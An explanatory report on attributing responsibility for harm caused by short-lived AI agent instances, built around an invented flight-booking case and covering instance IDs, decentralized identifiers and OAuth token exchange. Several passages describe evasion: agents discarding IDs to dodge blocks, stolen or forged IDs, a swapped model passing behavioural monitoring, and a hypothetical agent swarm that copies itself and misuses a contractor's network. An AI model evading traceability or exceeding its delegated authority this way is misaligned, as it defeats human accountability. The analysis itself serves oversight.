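# Attributing Responsibility for Actions Taken by Short-Lived AI Instances

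## What has to be established when a short-lived AI instance causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages, running code or buying things. People and companies let such agents act for them, and when one of them causes a loss, somebody will want to know who has to make it good. Courts have long experience of that question with employees, messengers and machinery. AI agents add an awkward fact: the thing that acted may have run for less than a minute, and may have stopped weeks before anyone complained. (Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, for a person who acts for another, the principal, under that other's control. Whether an AI agent can ever be an agent in that sense is a separate matter, and the shared word settles nothing.)

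Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give an example in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is so far only their own proposal. In the example, a user asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user receives a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. They want a refund but cannot find out whether their own agent, the agency's or the airline's was at fault.

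Three invented details make the case easier to reason about. The user had set a limit of 400 euros, the ticket cost 2,300 euros, and the user's agent had started a sub-agent to deal with the agency. This sub-agent was another AI instance whose only job was to get the booking made. It existed for 40 seconds and was gone by the time the user opened the confirmation e-mail.

### One model, many instances

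A model is a trained system, consisting of an architecture and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. An instance is one running use of that model, with its own instructions, context and history. A company can run thousands of instances at once, all with the same weights. Someone who blames "the model" for the business-class ticket is therefore blaming a system that may have booked sensible flights for other people in the same 40 seconds.

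*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by the user who started it and its context window, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next output (instructions, earlier messages, results from tools). A chat session is roughly one instance, and regenerating a reply starts a new one. This working definition leaves out memory, and its boundaries are less clear for agents that carry notes from one session into the next. It still identifies the right kind of unit, because two instances of one model can behave quite differently if their users told them different things, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned. A user account is too coarse to separate them, and so is an API token, the string a program uses to identify itself to an online service, because it usually belongs to a user or a device.

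Identifying the hardware does not help much either. A provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip processes many users' conversations at once. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) therefore distinguish the physical instance, which is the hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever it is computed. They want to know which of these, if any, is a mind, but the virtual instance is the useful unit for liability because it has one set of instructions and one history.

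Some services switch a conversation from one model to another partway through, for example from a standard model to a slower one that reasons at length. The philosopher David Chalmers counts one entity across the switch, which he calls a thread, while Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count two virtual instances. An investigator can probably work with either view, provided the log shows which model produced each step.

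How long an instance lasts depends on its task. A sub-agent with a single task could plausibly last forty seconds, while Kühlewind and Birkholz mention a procurement agent that manages orders over days or weeks. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the technology news site The Decoder reported a median of about 45 seconds of uninterrupted work per turn. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. One session can contain many turns.

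### How an instance starts others

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide for Claude Code users, describes the mechanism in a real product. When a task fits a sub-agent's description, the main instance writes a message setting out the task, and Claude Code starts a new instance. The new instance normally starts with the sub-agent's own instructions, the delegation message, and usually some standing project files, but none of the conversation so far. It uses the tools it has permission to use and sends a final report back to the parent. A sub-agent can start other sub-agents, down to five levels below the main conversation, and several can run at the same time, some of them on a different and cheaper model.

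This design saves space in the parent's context, as intended, but it also narrows the evidence by restricting what passes between the two agents. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the prompt is the only channel from parent to sub-agent. If the user's agent left the 400-euro limit out of its delegation message, the sub-agent was never given that limit. The parent then receives the sub-agent's final message and may summarise even that before the user sees it. "Your flight is booked" could be an accurate summary of 40 seconds in which the sub-agent asked for economy fares, got none, and took the only seat on offer.

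The exception in Claude Code is a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits its parent's whole conversation. If the flight sub-agent had been a fork, its context would have included the limit, and the user would have a different complaint. An investigator therefore needs to establish how the sub-agent began as well as what it did.

### What is left when an instance ends

When an instance stops, its working context is lost unless someone has saved it. Part of that context is text, which a log can keep. The rest is intermediate numbers that the model computes from the text and uses to produce each new word. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links feeding a single prediction after only 100 earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) in Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones. Providers do not normally archive these numbers. Someone with the full text and the same weights can recompute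 them approximately, but they cannot be recovered without the text.

Files can also be lost. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* lets a model write and run Python code inside a container, a walled-off virtual machine. A container expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then discards its files and memory, which can't be recovered, but leaves a snapshot of its metadata visible. A later investigator could learn that the container had existed but would need another source to find out what was in it. OpenAI advises developers to treat containers as temporary and to store what they need on their own systems. The private keys that a short-lived instance uses to prove its identity usually disappear too.

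A good deal of evidence survives the instance, though. Claude Code writes each sub-agent's transcript to a separate file on the user's computer, under the sub-agent's ID, and deletes it after 30 days by default. While the file exists, the user can have most sub-agents resumed with all their earlier tool calls and results. Under the default setting, a user who first noticed the 2,300 euros on a card statement five weeks later would find the transcript deleted. The companies that host models may also hold session logs tied to accounts. The tracing method in *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) relies on such logs, because an outsider who sees only an agent's harmful behaviour cannot reliably trace it to the account behind it. The ticket, the payment and the messages to the agency also remain, along with whatever the agency and the airline recorded.

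The end of an AI instance and the loss of its records are separate events, but legal writing on the subject tends to focus on the instance's disappearance. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story that treats the two as one. In 2030, a householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the AI agents involved were "spun down months ago", and nobody will claim the one that approved the routing, which called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". The story correctly shows that a self-given name is unreliable, since any program can print any name. But although the instances were always going to end, whether any of their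 records remained three months later depended on retention settings that people choose.

### Four questions inside "who did it?"

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, write that when an AI agent causes harm, investigators have to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. They judged the technical frameworks for doing so to be at an early stage. Their sentence already contains two questions, and a dispute over money needs two more. For the flight they look like this:

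1. Which instance acted? The 40-second sub-agent placed the order, but the business-class fare may have entered the deal through the agency's agent or the airline's.
2. Under whose authority did it act? The user gave permission for a cheap flight. How much of that permission, and which of its limits, reached the sub-agent is another matter, and it is not obvious whether the agency's agent was acting for the user, for the agency or for both.
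3. What did it do, and why? Perhaps the limit dropped out of the delegation message. Perhaps the airline's agent described the fare misleadingly, or the sub-agent had the limit in its context and bought the ticket anyway.
4. Who must answer for it? Some person or company ends up 2,300 euros poorer. The candidates are the user, the companies that ran the three agents, and possibly the developers of the models underneath.

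Proving one of these facts does not prove the others. A complete transcript of the sub-agent would show that it placed the order, but not whether the airline's agent had misdescribed the fare. Proof that the sub-agent had permission to buy tickets would not show what the user had asked for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Blycha and colleagues have reason to overstate this gap because they are arguing for their own registration system, but they are right that it exists, since a login procedure cannot decide a question of law.

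The instance that chose an action may not be the one that carried it out. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for AI agents, requires every entry in a system's log to name the whole chain of parties from the original principal downwards, written [p₀, p₁, …, pₖ]. It must also name the agent that selected the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool it used, the authority in force at that moment, and the constraints the system checked, with their outcomes. For the purchase, p₀ is the user, p₁ the user's agent and p₂ the sub-agent. p₁ may have chosen the business-class fare and p₂ placed the order, or p₂ may have done both. The log entry "the agent booked the ticket" fits either case, so *SARC* does not let a parent's log replace a sub-agent's details with a summary.

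How much of this must be established depends on who is suing whom. If one company runs both the user's agent and the sub-agent, a claim against that company may succeed even if nobody works out which of the two went wrong. In a dispute between the agency and the airline, the claim would fail without that finding, since each will blame the other's agent. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the link from an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, and "thick identity" for the kind that would distinguish AI actors with goals of their own.

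"Responsible" is also ambiguous. Anything that made a difference to the outcome is causally responsible for it, so the missing limit, the airline's offer, and the user's decision to let software spend money can all be causally responsible at once. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and it seems to require someone who could have understood and chosen otherwise. Even the basics of whether an instance could qualify are disputed. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for a lasting individual to exist; Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's internal links carry over far more than the transcript does. Legal responsibility is a duty to pay or to suffer a penalty under some rule, and it can fall on a company, which has no mind, or on an employer who did nothing wrong. A court could therefore decide who pays for the ticket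 without resolving the dispute about minds. Arbel and colleagues, who want the law to be able to sanction AIs directly, base their case on incentives and state that it does not depend on consciousness.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and tokens

Most of the evidence in such a dispute is digital, and a digital record is weak evidence if the company that stands to lose from it could have altered it. A few cryptographic tools help with this problem.

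A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different string, and if the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore hand over the hash of a conversation now, keep the contents private, and later show a court that it has not altered the conversation since. The hash cannot be used to recover a conversation that the company has deleted.

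A *private key* and a *public key* are a matched pair of values that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone, because today's computers can't feasibly work out the private key from the public one if the keys are long enough.

A *digital signature* is a string that software computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this exact message was signed with that private key, but not whether the message was true. The check still works after the instance and its private key are gone, as long as somebody has kept the public key and a record of whose it was.

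An *access token* is data that a program presents to an online service to show what it may do there, usually for a limited time. Kühlewind and Birkholz print a sample token that lets an agent called agent-42, acting for user-123, write to a calendar until a stated hour. A token for the flight could similarly let the sub-agent buy tickets, but unless somebody had written the 400-euro limit into it, a purchase for 2,300 euros would go through.

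## Giving each instance an identifier

When the user complains about the 2,300-euro ticket the sub-agent bought, the airline can look up the order, the payment and probably the token that came with the request, but none of these identifies the sub-agent. An obvious remedy is to give every instance its own identifier and attach it to whatever the instance does. Chan and colleagues developed this idea in 2024, and their paper is still a good place to start, partly because they are frank about where the idea fails.

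### An identifier and its attributes

They model the ID on an aircraft's tail number. An inspector can use the tail number of a particular Boeing 747 to find that plane's maintenance history and facts about all 747s. An AI instance's ID would have two parts. The *identifier* is a unique string that refers to the instance, and the *attributes* are facts about the instance that the ID contains or links to.

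Chan and colleagues assume a simple format for the string, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. They use "system" to mean a model together with the software that runs it for users. Instances of the same system share the first part of the string and differ in the second. In the flight case, the user's agent might be `tripbot-3:81c4` and its sub-agent `tripbot-3:9d07`.

Almost anything could be an attribute, including past incidents, safety test results, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set the system up), stored memory, and the user's name. An attribute can apply to one instance, to everything one user runs, or to every version of a system. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest only a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of the system's known incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.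 Those IDs would help most in the traveller's case. An investigator could trace `9d07`, the ID on the order, to `81c4`, the agent that wrote the delegation message, and the deployer could then look up the account.

The paper leaves open how long an ID should stay accessible after its instance has stopped. Storage sets some limit, and the right period probably depends on the use. Banks, for comparison, must keep certain records for fixed periods.

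### What counts as one instance

The paper's appendix replaces its working definition of an instance (one user and one context window) with a more general one. Under the new definition, an instance begins when somebody loads a system for an initial user, and it consists of that loading and the history of interaction since. The initial user can be a person, a group or another piece of software, so a sub-agent counts as an instance whose initial user is its parent agent. The history can be longer than the model's context window, so the definition can also cover agents with stored memory.

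The line is drawn there because an instance's history can affect what it does now. If an instance malfunctioned an hour ago, anyone dealing with it now would want to know, since the cause may still be in its history. What a stranger's instance did an hour ago has no such effect unless the two instances have exchanged messages or changed something they share, such as a bank account.

Copies and combinations need extra rules. In a *branch*, someone copies the inputs of instance A to start instance C. Chan and colleagues count C as new because A and C can then diverge. In a *merge*, instances A and B combine into a third, AB. Their example is software that makes two users' instances debate each other and sends both users the result. They also count AB as new, because each user may keep their original instance running alongside it. In both cases, the new ID can include links to the instances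 that the new one came from.

A footnote to these rules is more important than it looks. One could just as well define C to include everything that happened to A before the copying. But if C's ID has a link to A's, a reader can find the same information under either definition, so for the purposes of an ID it no longer matters which one we choose. That takes a good deal of weight off the metaphysics. (The abstraction does leak a little. Two instances that share a chip can in principle disturb each other's calculations, though it would be an unusual lawsuit that turned on this.)

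### Who would issue and check the IDs

The deployer is the natural issuer of IDs because it knows when a user presses "new chat". The paper proposes rules of thumb for less clear events. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reloads it, because its earlier incidents are still relevant. If a customer fine-tunes a system (trains it further on their own data), the system half of the ID is replaced with a new one that links to the old one.

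The deployer then sends the ID with every request to an outside service. Services, users and other instances would check it when they receive it, while auditors and regulators would get it later from those recipients or from records. Some recipients would have to pass it on. A bank that handles a payment for an AI agent should show the agent's ID to the payee, and a company that builds a product on another company's model should give its customers the ID of the underlying instance.

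Deployers cannot track every instance, though. A user can write a program that queries two companies' models and combines the answers, and neither company would notice that this had created a third instance. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new window, which loses the link to the original instance. A deployer could look for such copies by comparing the inputs of a user's different instances, but Chan and colleagues think such invasive monitoring may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

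In one of the paper's scenarios, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts sub-agents, possibly at several deployers, and each one presents its ID to a telephone service, which records it with the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if they need the logs, and follow the links from child to parent until they reach the user. The scammer has no wish to take part in this, so the pressure to carry an ID has to come from the telephone service, which can refuse a line to any agent without one. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might have found the user through internet addresses anyway, so in this case the ID may only save time.

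The other incentives work similarly. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs before large transactions, services could slow down requests that lack one, and big companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Web browsers created a similar incentive when they began warning people about sites without encrypted connections. The paper argues against a universal requirement and proposes focusing on agents that move significant sums or contact people, while keeping services open to agents without IDs. It doesn't specify what counts as a significant sum, so it is unclear whether the price of an airline ticket would qualify.

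As of 2026, many projects aim to identify AI agents, but there is no common scheme. In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). A month earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, was joining a project to show who is behind an agent.

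### Two other ways to do it

A deployer-run scheme leaves a gap where there is no deployer, or where several companies have no registrar they all trust. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to do without a registrar by using *decentralized identifiers*. Software generates a key pair for the agent, derives the identifier from the public key, and records the identifier on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. To check that it is dealing with that agent, a service sends a fresh message, the agent signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key on record. The human owner signs one statement of ownership and another stating what the agent may do and until when.

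The other approach is a policy principle called *traceable identity*, one of ten principles for managing AI agents that came out of a May 2026 meeting of scientists, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore. Under this principle, agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers, along with credentials that have a stated scope, expire, and that agents cannot choose to pass to one another. Agent developers would build the issuing system, deployers would manage the credentials, and cloud platforms would tie each credential to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen credential would not work elsewhere.

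| | Instance IDs (2024) | Decentralized identifiers (2026) | Traceable identity principle (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the identifier names | One instance, with its initial user and history | An agent that holds a particular private key | An agentic system; attribution may go to an agent or to a whole deployment |
| Who issues it | The deployer | Nobody centrally: software derives it from the agent's key, and the owner signs a claim of ownership | The deployer, through a system the agent's developer builds |
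| Who verifies it | Services, users and other instances; later, auditors and regulators | Any service, against the public ledger | Whoever deals with the agent |
| What happens when the instance ends | The ID stays accessible for a period yet to be fixed; a reloaded conversation gets it back | The permission expires or the owner revokes it; the ledger entry stays | Credentials expire; if an agent outlives the user's session, the organisation needs a policy on renewal |

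Decentralized identifiers look strongest on permanence, since the ledger entry will outlast the agent and any deployer's retention period, but they are a poor fit for a 40-second sub-agent. In Ramil and colleagues' worked example, the ledger adds a block of entries every 12 seconds, and an entry becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes. A service is supposed to rely only on final entries. If the user's agent had registered its sub-agent when it started, the airline could not have confirmed the sub-agent's identity until more than three minutes after it had stopped running.

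To reduce the delay from slow checks, the paper proposes letting a service verify an agent once and store the result for a while. This works for an agent that trades every day for a month. A developer with thousands of brief sub-agents would more likely register only the parent and let the sub-agents use its key, which would make them indistinguishable on the ledger. The registration fee also discourages registering each sub-agent. Ramil and colleagues count the fee as a defence against attackers who create identities in bulk, but an honest agent that starts seventeen helpers would have to pay it seventeen times.

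### Six difficulties in counting AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib list six reasons why AIs are hard to count. Their list concerns thick identity, which means sorting AIs into separate actors with stable goals. An instance ID only has to identify a single instance, and some of the six reasons are much less of a problem for that than others.

In the *swarm* case, the seventeen copies and the instance that started them would have eighteen IDs, with each copy's ID linked to the first instance's. An investigator could then ask which instance approved the illegal connection without deciding whether the eighteen are one agent. The IDs would help less if the aim were to deter the AIs themselves. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing Anna for what Betty did then deters nobody, and a sensible rule would treat the pair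 as one. Copies that share a goal in this way would need a single legal identity, so giving each its own ID would divide them wrongly.

*Copying* raises the old puzzle of which copy is the original. The branch rule avoids it by giving the copy a new ID linked to the old one, but this works only if somebody notices the copy. Decentralized identifiers are especially weak here because holding the private key is the only proof of identity, so services can't distinguish a copy that has the key from the original.

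In *gradual replacement*, an agent's weights, system prompt and context are replaced over time until little of the original is left. Chan and colleagues would change the system half of the ID when the model changes. They also mention finer identifiers, which would refer to an instance only during a specific period. These seem right for a dispute over money, because the court needs to know which configuration was running when the agent sent the order. It doesn't have to decide whether the agent "survived" last month's update.

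Deployers can generate an identifier for each instance at no cost, so *rapid creation and destruction* is hardly a problem for the identifier itself. But the identifier is useful only while the deployer keeps the transcript it leads to.

Tracing actions is harder when models from different companies are involved, as in the householder's story, where instances of Claude, GPT, Qwen and Alexa all contribute to the harmful result. Each company can number its own instances, but a link from one company's instance to another's exists only if the first sends its ID and the second stores it. Qwen's weights are free to download, so the Qwen instances may have been running on somebody's own computer with no deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service that would issue IDs to such users, modelled on the one that issues security certificates to websites, but they leave the details to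 later work. Meanwhile, links are likely to be missing where someone had a reason to avoid being traced.

*Limited observability*, the last of the six, means that nobody can read an AI's goals from its weights. Observers have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances with different goals can behave alike. An ID doesn't change this. It helps an investigator find the right transcript, but the transcript may not explain why the sub-agent bought that ticket.

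### When two instances belong to the same system

The system half of the identifier assumes that people agree on when two instances run the same system. The EU's AI Act only partly settles this question. It puts special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for border control or the management of critical infrastructure. A provider must show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must monitor it afterwards. If the system undergoes a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose, it counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. The Act therefore has a rule for whether a system is still the same after a change but, as Ferrario (2026) points out in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, no rule for whether two systems on the market at the same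 time are the same.

One of Ferrario's examples is a public tender. A vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems, A and B, which use the same open-source models and have passed the same tests. A is faster and costs much more. The authorities say the two are the same device, because passengers queue anyway, but the vendor says they are different products. The lack of a test for whether two systems are the same is more serious after an accident. If one hospital's triage software causes harm and the vendor sells similar software under three other names, the authorities have to decide whether a withdrawal or a warning to users applies to those products too. Medical device law has a notion of "equivalence", which lets a manufacturer rely on another device's clinical data if it can show that the two are similar enough. Ferrario finds no comparable test for stand-alone high-risk AI.

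Ferrario proposes that two systems are identical at a given time if they have the same technical function, the same *trustworthiness profile* (the requirements for their intended use, such as accuracy or fairness) and the same *trustworthiness level*, a combined measure of how well they meet those requirements. An auditor could at least check this. The weak point is the combined measure. Ferrario accepts that its weightings depend on the context and the designer, so a vendor could choose weightings that make two systems count as the same or different, whichever is more profitable. As a safeguard, he would require vendors to declare and justify their choices in a standard format. *Operational Identity* (2026), a paper on auditing rules of sameness, credits him with making one criterion explicit but takes no position on whether trustworthiness is the right basis.

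A flight-booking agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but the example still shows why an ID needs both halves. By Ferrario's test, the user's agent and its sub-agent would most likely be one system, because they share the same model and software. That is the right result if `tripbot-3` tends to drop spending limits, because the fix should then reach every instance. But it doesn't help identify which of the two chose business class.

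### Why a name alone proves nothing

Any program can call itself `tripbot-3:9d07`. According to Chan and colleagues, the airline can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, really comes from the author it names, and belongs to the instance presenting it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Ordinary web encryption deals with alteration, and a deployer's digital signature deals with forgery. Theft of a genuine ID is harder to stop because anyone can copy a signed ID. The defence is to bind the ID cryptographically to the instance's particular outputs, as some cameras and image editors already do when they attach signed records of origin to pictures.

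A genuine ID shows only that the deployer issued it to this instance. The information the deployer provides about the instance may still be wrong. As of April 2024, for instance, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so a genuine ID could have led to an outdated description.

The model behind a valid ID can also change without anyone updating the record. Ramil and colleagues register a hash of the model's weights, but a service cannot check it later because owners do not hand over their weights. They monitor the agent's behaviour instead. In their example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alarm when a response time differs from 200 by more than 45, as a reading of 280 does. They acknowledge that a substitute model would pass if it stayed within the limits on every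 monitored measure. A slow network could also trigger a false alarm. The example uses 30 days of observations, but an instance that runs for 40 seconds and makes one purchase provides far too little data to establish what is normal for it.

Naming schemes based on internet domains are more modest and perhaps more practical. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft specification in which an agent's name consists of a version number and a domain name. Another agent can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that whoever is answering holds the right key. The user's agent could have used such a check to confirm it was dealing with the agency's real booking agent. However, the name identifies a service, and every instance behind that service would share it. That might well be enough for a claim against the agency.

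An agent can also omit its ID. Users who run their own models have no deployer to attach one, and a deployer may decline to take part. A service can turn away agents without IDs, but it will lose some honest customers. An agent with a bad record can also drop its ID and start again under a new one. Chan and colleagues describe services that block a malfunctioning agent by its ID, which works if the agent is merely broken, but someone who wants to misbehave can get around the block by opening a new chat. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or setting up a fake company. They add that even careful users have some reason to prefer agents that nobody can trace to them, since anyone who runs an agent risks liability.

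The remedy for discarded names is to tie each name to something hard to replace, such as a registration fee or a verified customer account. Both shift identification from the instance toward the person or company behind it. Decentralized identifiers do not fully do this, because the owner may be known only by another key. Ramil and colleagues admit that if such an owner's agent causes a loss, their protocol cannot force the owner to pay more than any collateral locked in beforehand.

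False identification may do more harm than no identification. If an attacker's agent makes purchases under `9d07`, the evidence will lead to an innocent traveller, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore say that IDs should probably not be the only or the conclusive evidence in an investigation. Even a correct ID only identifies the agent. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the emerging schemes to learning who is knocking, when you still have to decide whether to open the door. Access tokens and delegation chains are used to establish what the sub-agent had permission to buy.

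### What identifiers reveal about people

Several working groups discussed how to identify AI agents at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what this identification implies for the people the agents act for. A string such as `81c4` contains no information about its user, but if an airline, a pharmacy and a dating site all receive the same string, they can link their records, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people from site to site. The times and details of an agent's activities may then be enough to work out who the person is. The risk is greatest with long-running personal assistants, since one identifier could cover years of somebody's errands.

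Chan and colleagues raise further worries. The deployer's table linking IDs to accounts could leak, or a government could demand it. Services might rank users by their agents' records and unfairly exclude some. A company that recognises a particular person's assistant could also try to influence it, for example with text meant to steer it towards the company's products.

A sub-agent that exists for 40 seconds and visits one airline has an ID that nobody will see again, so companies can't use that ID to match their customers. But they can use the link to its parent. If `9d07` and the sub-agent that visits the pharmacy both openly name `81c4` as their parent, the airline and the pharmacy can match their customers. That link also makes the sub-agent traceable, so any scheme that hides it from the airline has to keep it somewhere else.

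One reply is to use *pairwise identifiers*, a different one for each service. The deployer can hash the instance's internal number together with the name of the service and a secret value. The airline then always sees the same string for that instance, but the pharmacy sees a different one, and neither can connect the two without the secret. OpenID Connect, a standard behind many "log in with" buttons, already allows this for human users. The deployer can still match the strings, so an investigator can too if the deployer kept the records and is willing to help. But the identifiers can't be used to trace an instance across services without the deployer. An airline that catches a malfunctioning agent can't warn a hotel by quoting the agent's identifier, because the hotel has a different one for the same agent. If the deployer has gone bankrupt or lost the secret, it may never be possible to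 match the strings in the airline's and the hotel's files.

Ramil and colleagues let an agent choose which attributes to show, so an auditor might see the owner but nothing about the model. But every disclosure includes the agent's main identifier, and in their example the same one appears in financial trading and in a supply chain. The agent's activities can therefore be linked even when its other attributes are hidden. An owner could prevent this by registering a separate identifier for each service, but would pay a fee for each one.

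The other reply is to disclose the sensitive parts only to investigators. The airline would receive an ID without the user's name or the ancestor links, and the authorities could obtain those when they had grounds to. Chan and colleagues consider this kind of selective disclosure but warn that recipients may pass the information on, deliberately or not. Selective disclosure also makes tracing slower and favours those who can get a warrant. The police can probably get one in a case of mass telephone fraud. A traveller who wants to know whether the agency's agent or the airline's was at fault has only a civil claim over 2,300 euros, and would first have to persuade a court to order disclosure or the companies to cooperate. Selective disclosure also does little to address the worry about governments, since they would be among those with access.

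## Proving whose authority an instance acted under

Suppose the traveller's agent had logged in to the booking agency with the traveller's own password. The agency's log would show that the traveller, `user-123`, bought a business-class ticket, just as it would if the traveller had bought it without the agent. Many agents work this way. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. If a deployer's agents all share one API key, the log identifies the deployer but neither the user nor the instance.

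The same thing happens with sub-agents. At a July 2026 meeting, according to the IETF's notes, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them. Every request then appears to the receiving service to come from the parent. If the sub-agent `tripbot-3:9d07` placed an order this way, an agency that recognised the user's agent, `tripbot-3:81c4`, would attribute the order to that parent agent.

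### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the usual definitions of impersonation and delegation. When A *impersonates* B, A receives B's rights within some context, and services there cannot distinguish A from B. Under *delegation*, A keeps a separate identity, and services can see that A is acting as B's representative. Impersonation leaves an investigator with no evidence that an agent was involved, though it is not necessarily reckless, since a server can limit it to a single minute or a single use.

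The standard extends OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one service access to their account on another without sharing their password. If you want an online calendar to read your itinerary from an airline, you log in at an *authorization server* and approve the request. The server gives the calendar an access token to present to the airline. An AI agent can take the calendar's place with little change, which is why most proposals for agents start from OAuth.

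### A token exchange, step by step

Token exchange is for a program that already has one token and needs another, perhaps for a different service or with fewer permissions. Say the traveller has approved the user's agent, and `81c4` holds a token to search for and book flights on behalf of `user-123`. It starts `9d07` and passes the token on. The sub-agent now asks the deployer's authorization server for a token of its own. (Assume for the moment that the agency accepts tokens from that server.) The request contains:

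- a `subject_token`, here the token that `81c4` passed on, which identifies the user;
- an `actor_token`, which identifies `9d07`;
- an `audience`, the service where the sub-agent will use the new token;
- a `scope`, the permissions it wants.

The server validates both tokens and normally authenticates the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server skips this authentication, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. The server must also decide whether `9d07` may act for this user. The subject token can include a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party allowed to become the actor. This works better for a permanent service than for a sub-agent like `9d07`, which did not exist when the server issued the first token. The deployer would probably need a general rule covering any sub-agent `81c4` starts.

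If all is well, the server signs and returns a new token. After the two delegations, from the user to `81c4` and from `81c4` to `9d07`, its contents could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.tripbot.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.agency.example",
  "nbf": 1793145600,
  "exp": 1793145660,
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "sub": "user-123",
  "act": {
    "sub": "tripbot-3:9d07",
    "act": {
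      "sub": "tripbot-3:81c4"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub`, short for subject, is the person on whose behalf the actors are working. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous one, so the oldest delegation is the deepest. `iss` is the server that issued the token, and `aud` is the service that should accept it. `nbf` and `exp` are the token's start and end times in seconds. They are 60 seconds apart, which is also the lifetime of a token in one of the standard's examples.

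The `actor_token` is optional. A request without it can only produce impersonation, in which the new token has a `sub` but no `act` and doesn't identify either instance. Even when a program sends an `actor_token`, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token will include both parties.

Two features of this token would matter in the traveller's dispute. The nested actors are for information only, and Jones and colleagues forbid services to use them in deciding whether to grant access. If the agency had blocked `81c4` last week for malfunctioning, it could not refuse `9d07` for having `81c4` in its history. The token's scope, `flights:book`, also doesn't include a price. Scopes are short strings whose meaning each service defines, so a limit of 400 euros takes effect only if the agency has defined a way to express it and enforces it.

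The history is also less dependable than it looks. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the path over several exchanges. They propose six profiles to supply them. McGuinness (2026) finds a similar inconsistency between types of token in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. For now, a service that receives a chain has to trust that the servers along the way copied it faithfully.

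### Credentials for a 40-second instance

`9d07` needs a source for its actor token and a way to prove its identity. A fixed API key is a poor choice. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an antipattern because they convey no identity, tend to last a long time, and work for anyone who copies them.

Kasselman and colleagues prefer to treat an agent as a *workload*, the industry term for a running piece of software, and to reuse the credentials that data centres already issue to workloads. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed system of this kind, and the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is standardising a more general version. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a *trust domain*, usually one organisation's systems, and a path within it, for example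 `spiffe://tripbot.example/agents/9d07`. When a workload starts, a provisioning service checks where it is running and what software it consists of. If both satisfy the organisation's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential with a new key pair, and automatically replaces both before they expire. Once a sub-agent has finished, its credential soon expires, so nobody has to cancel it.

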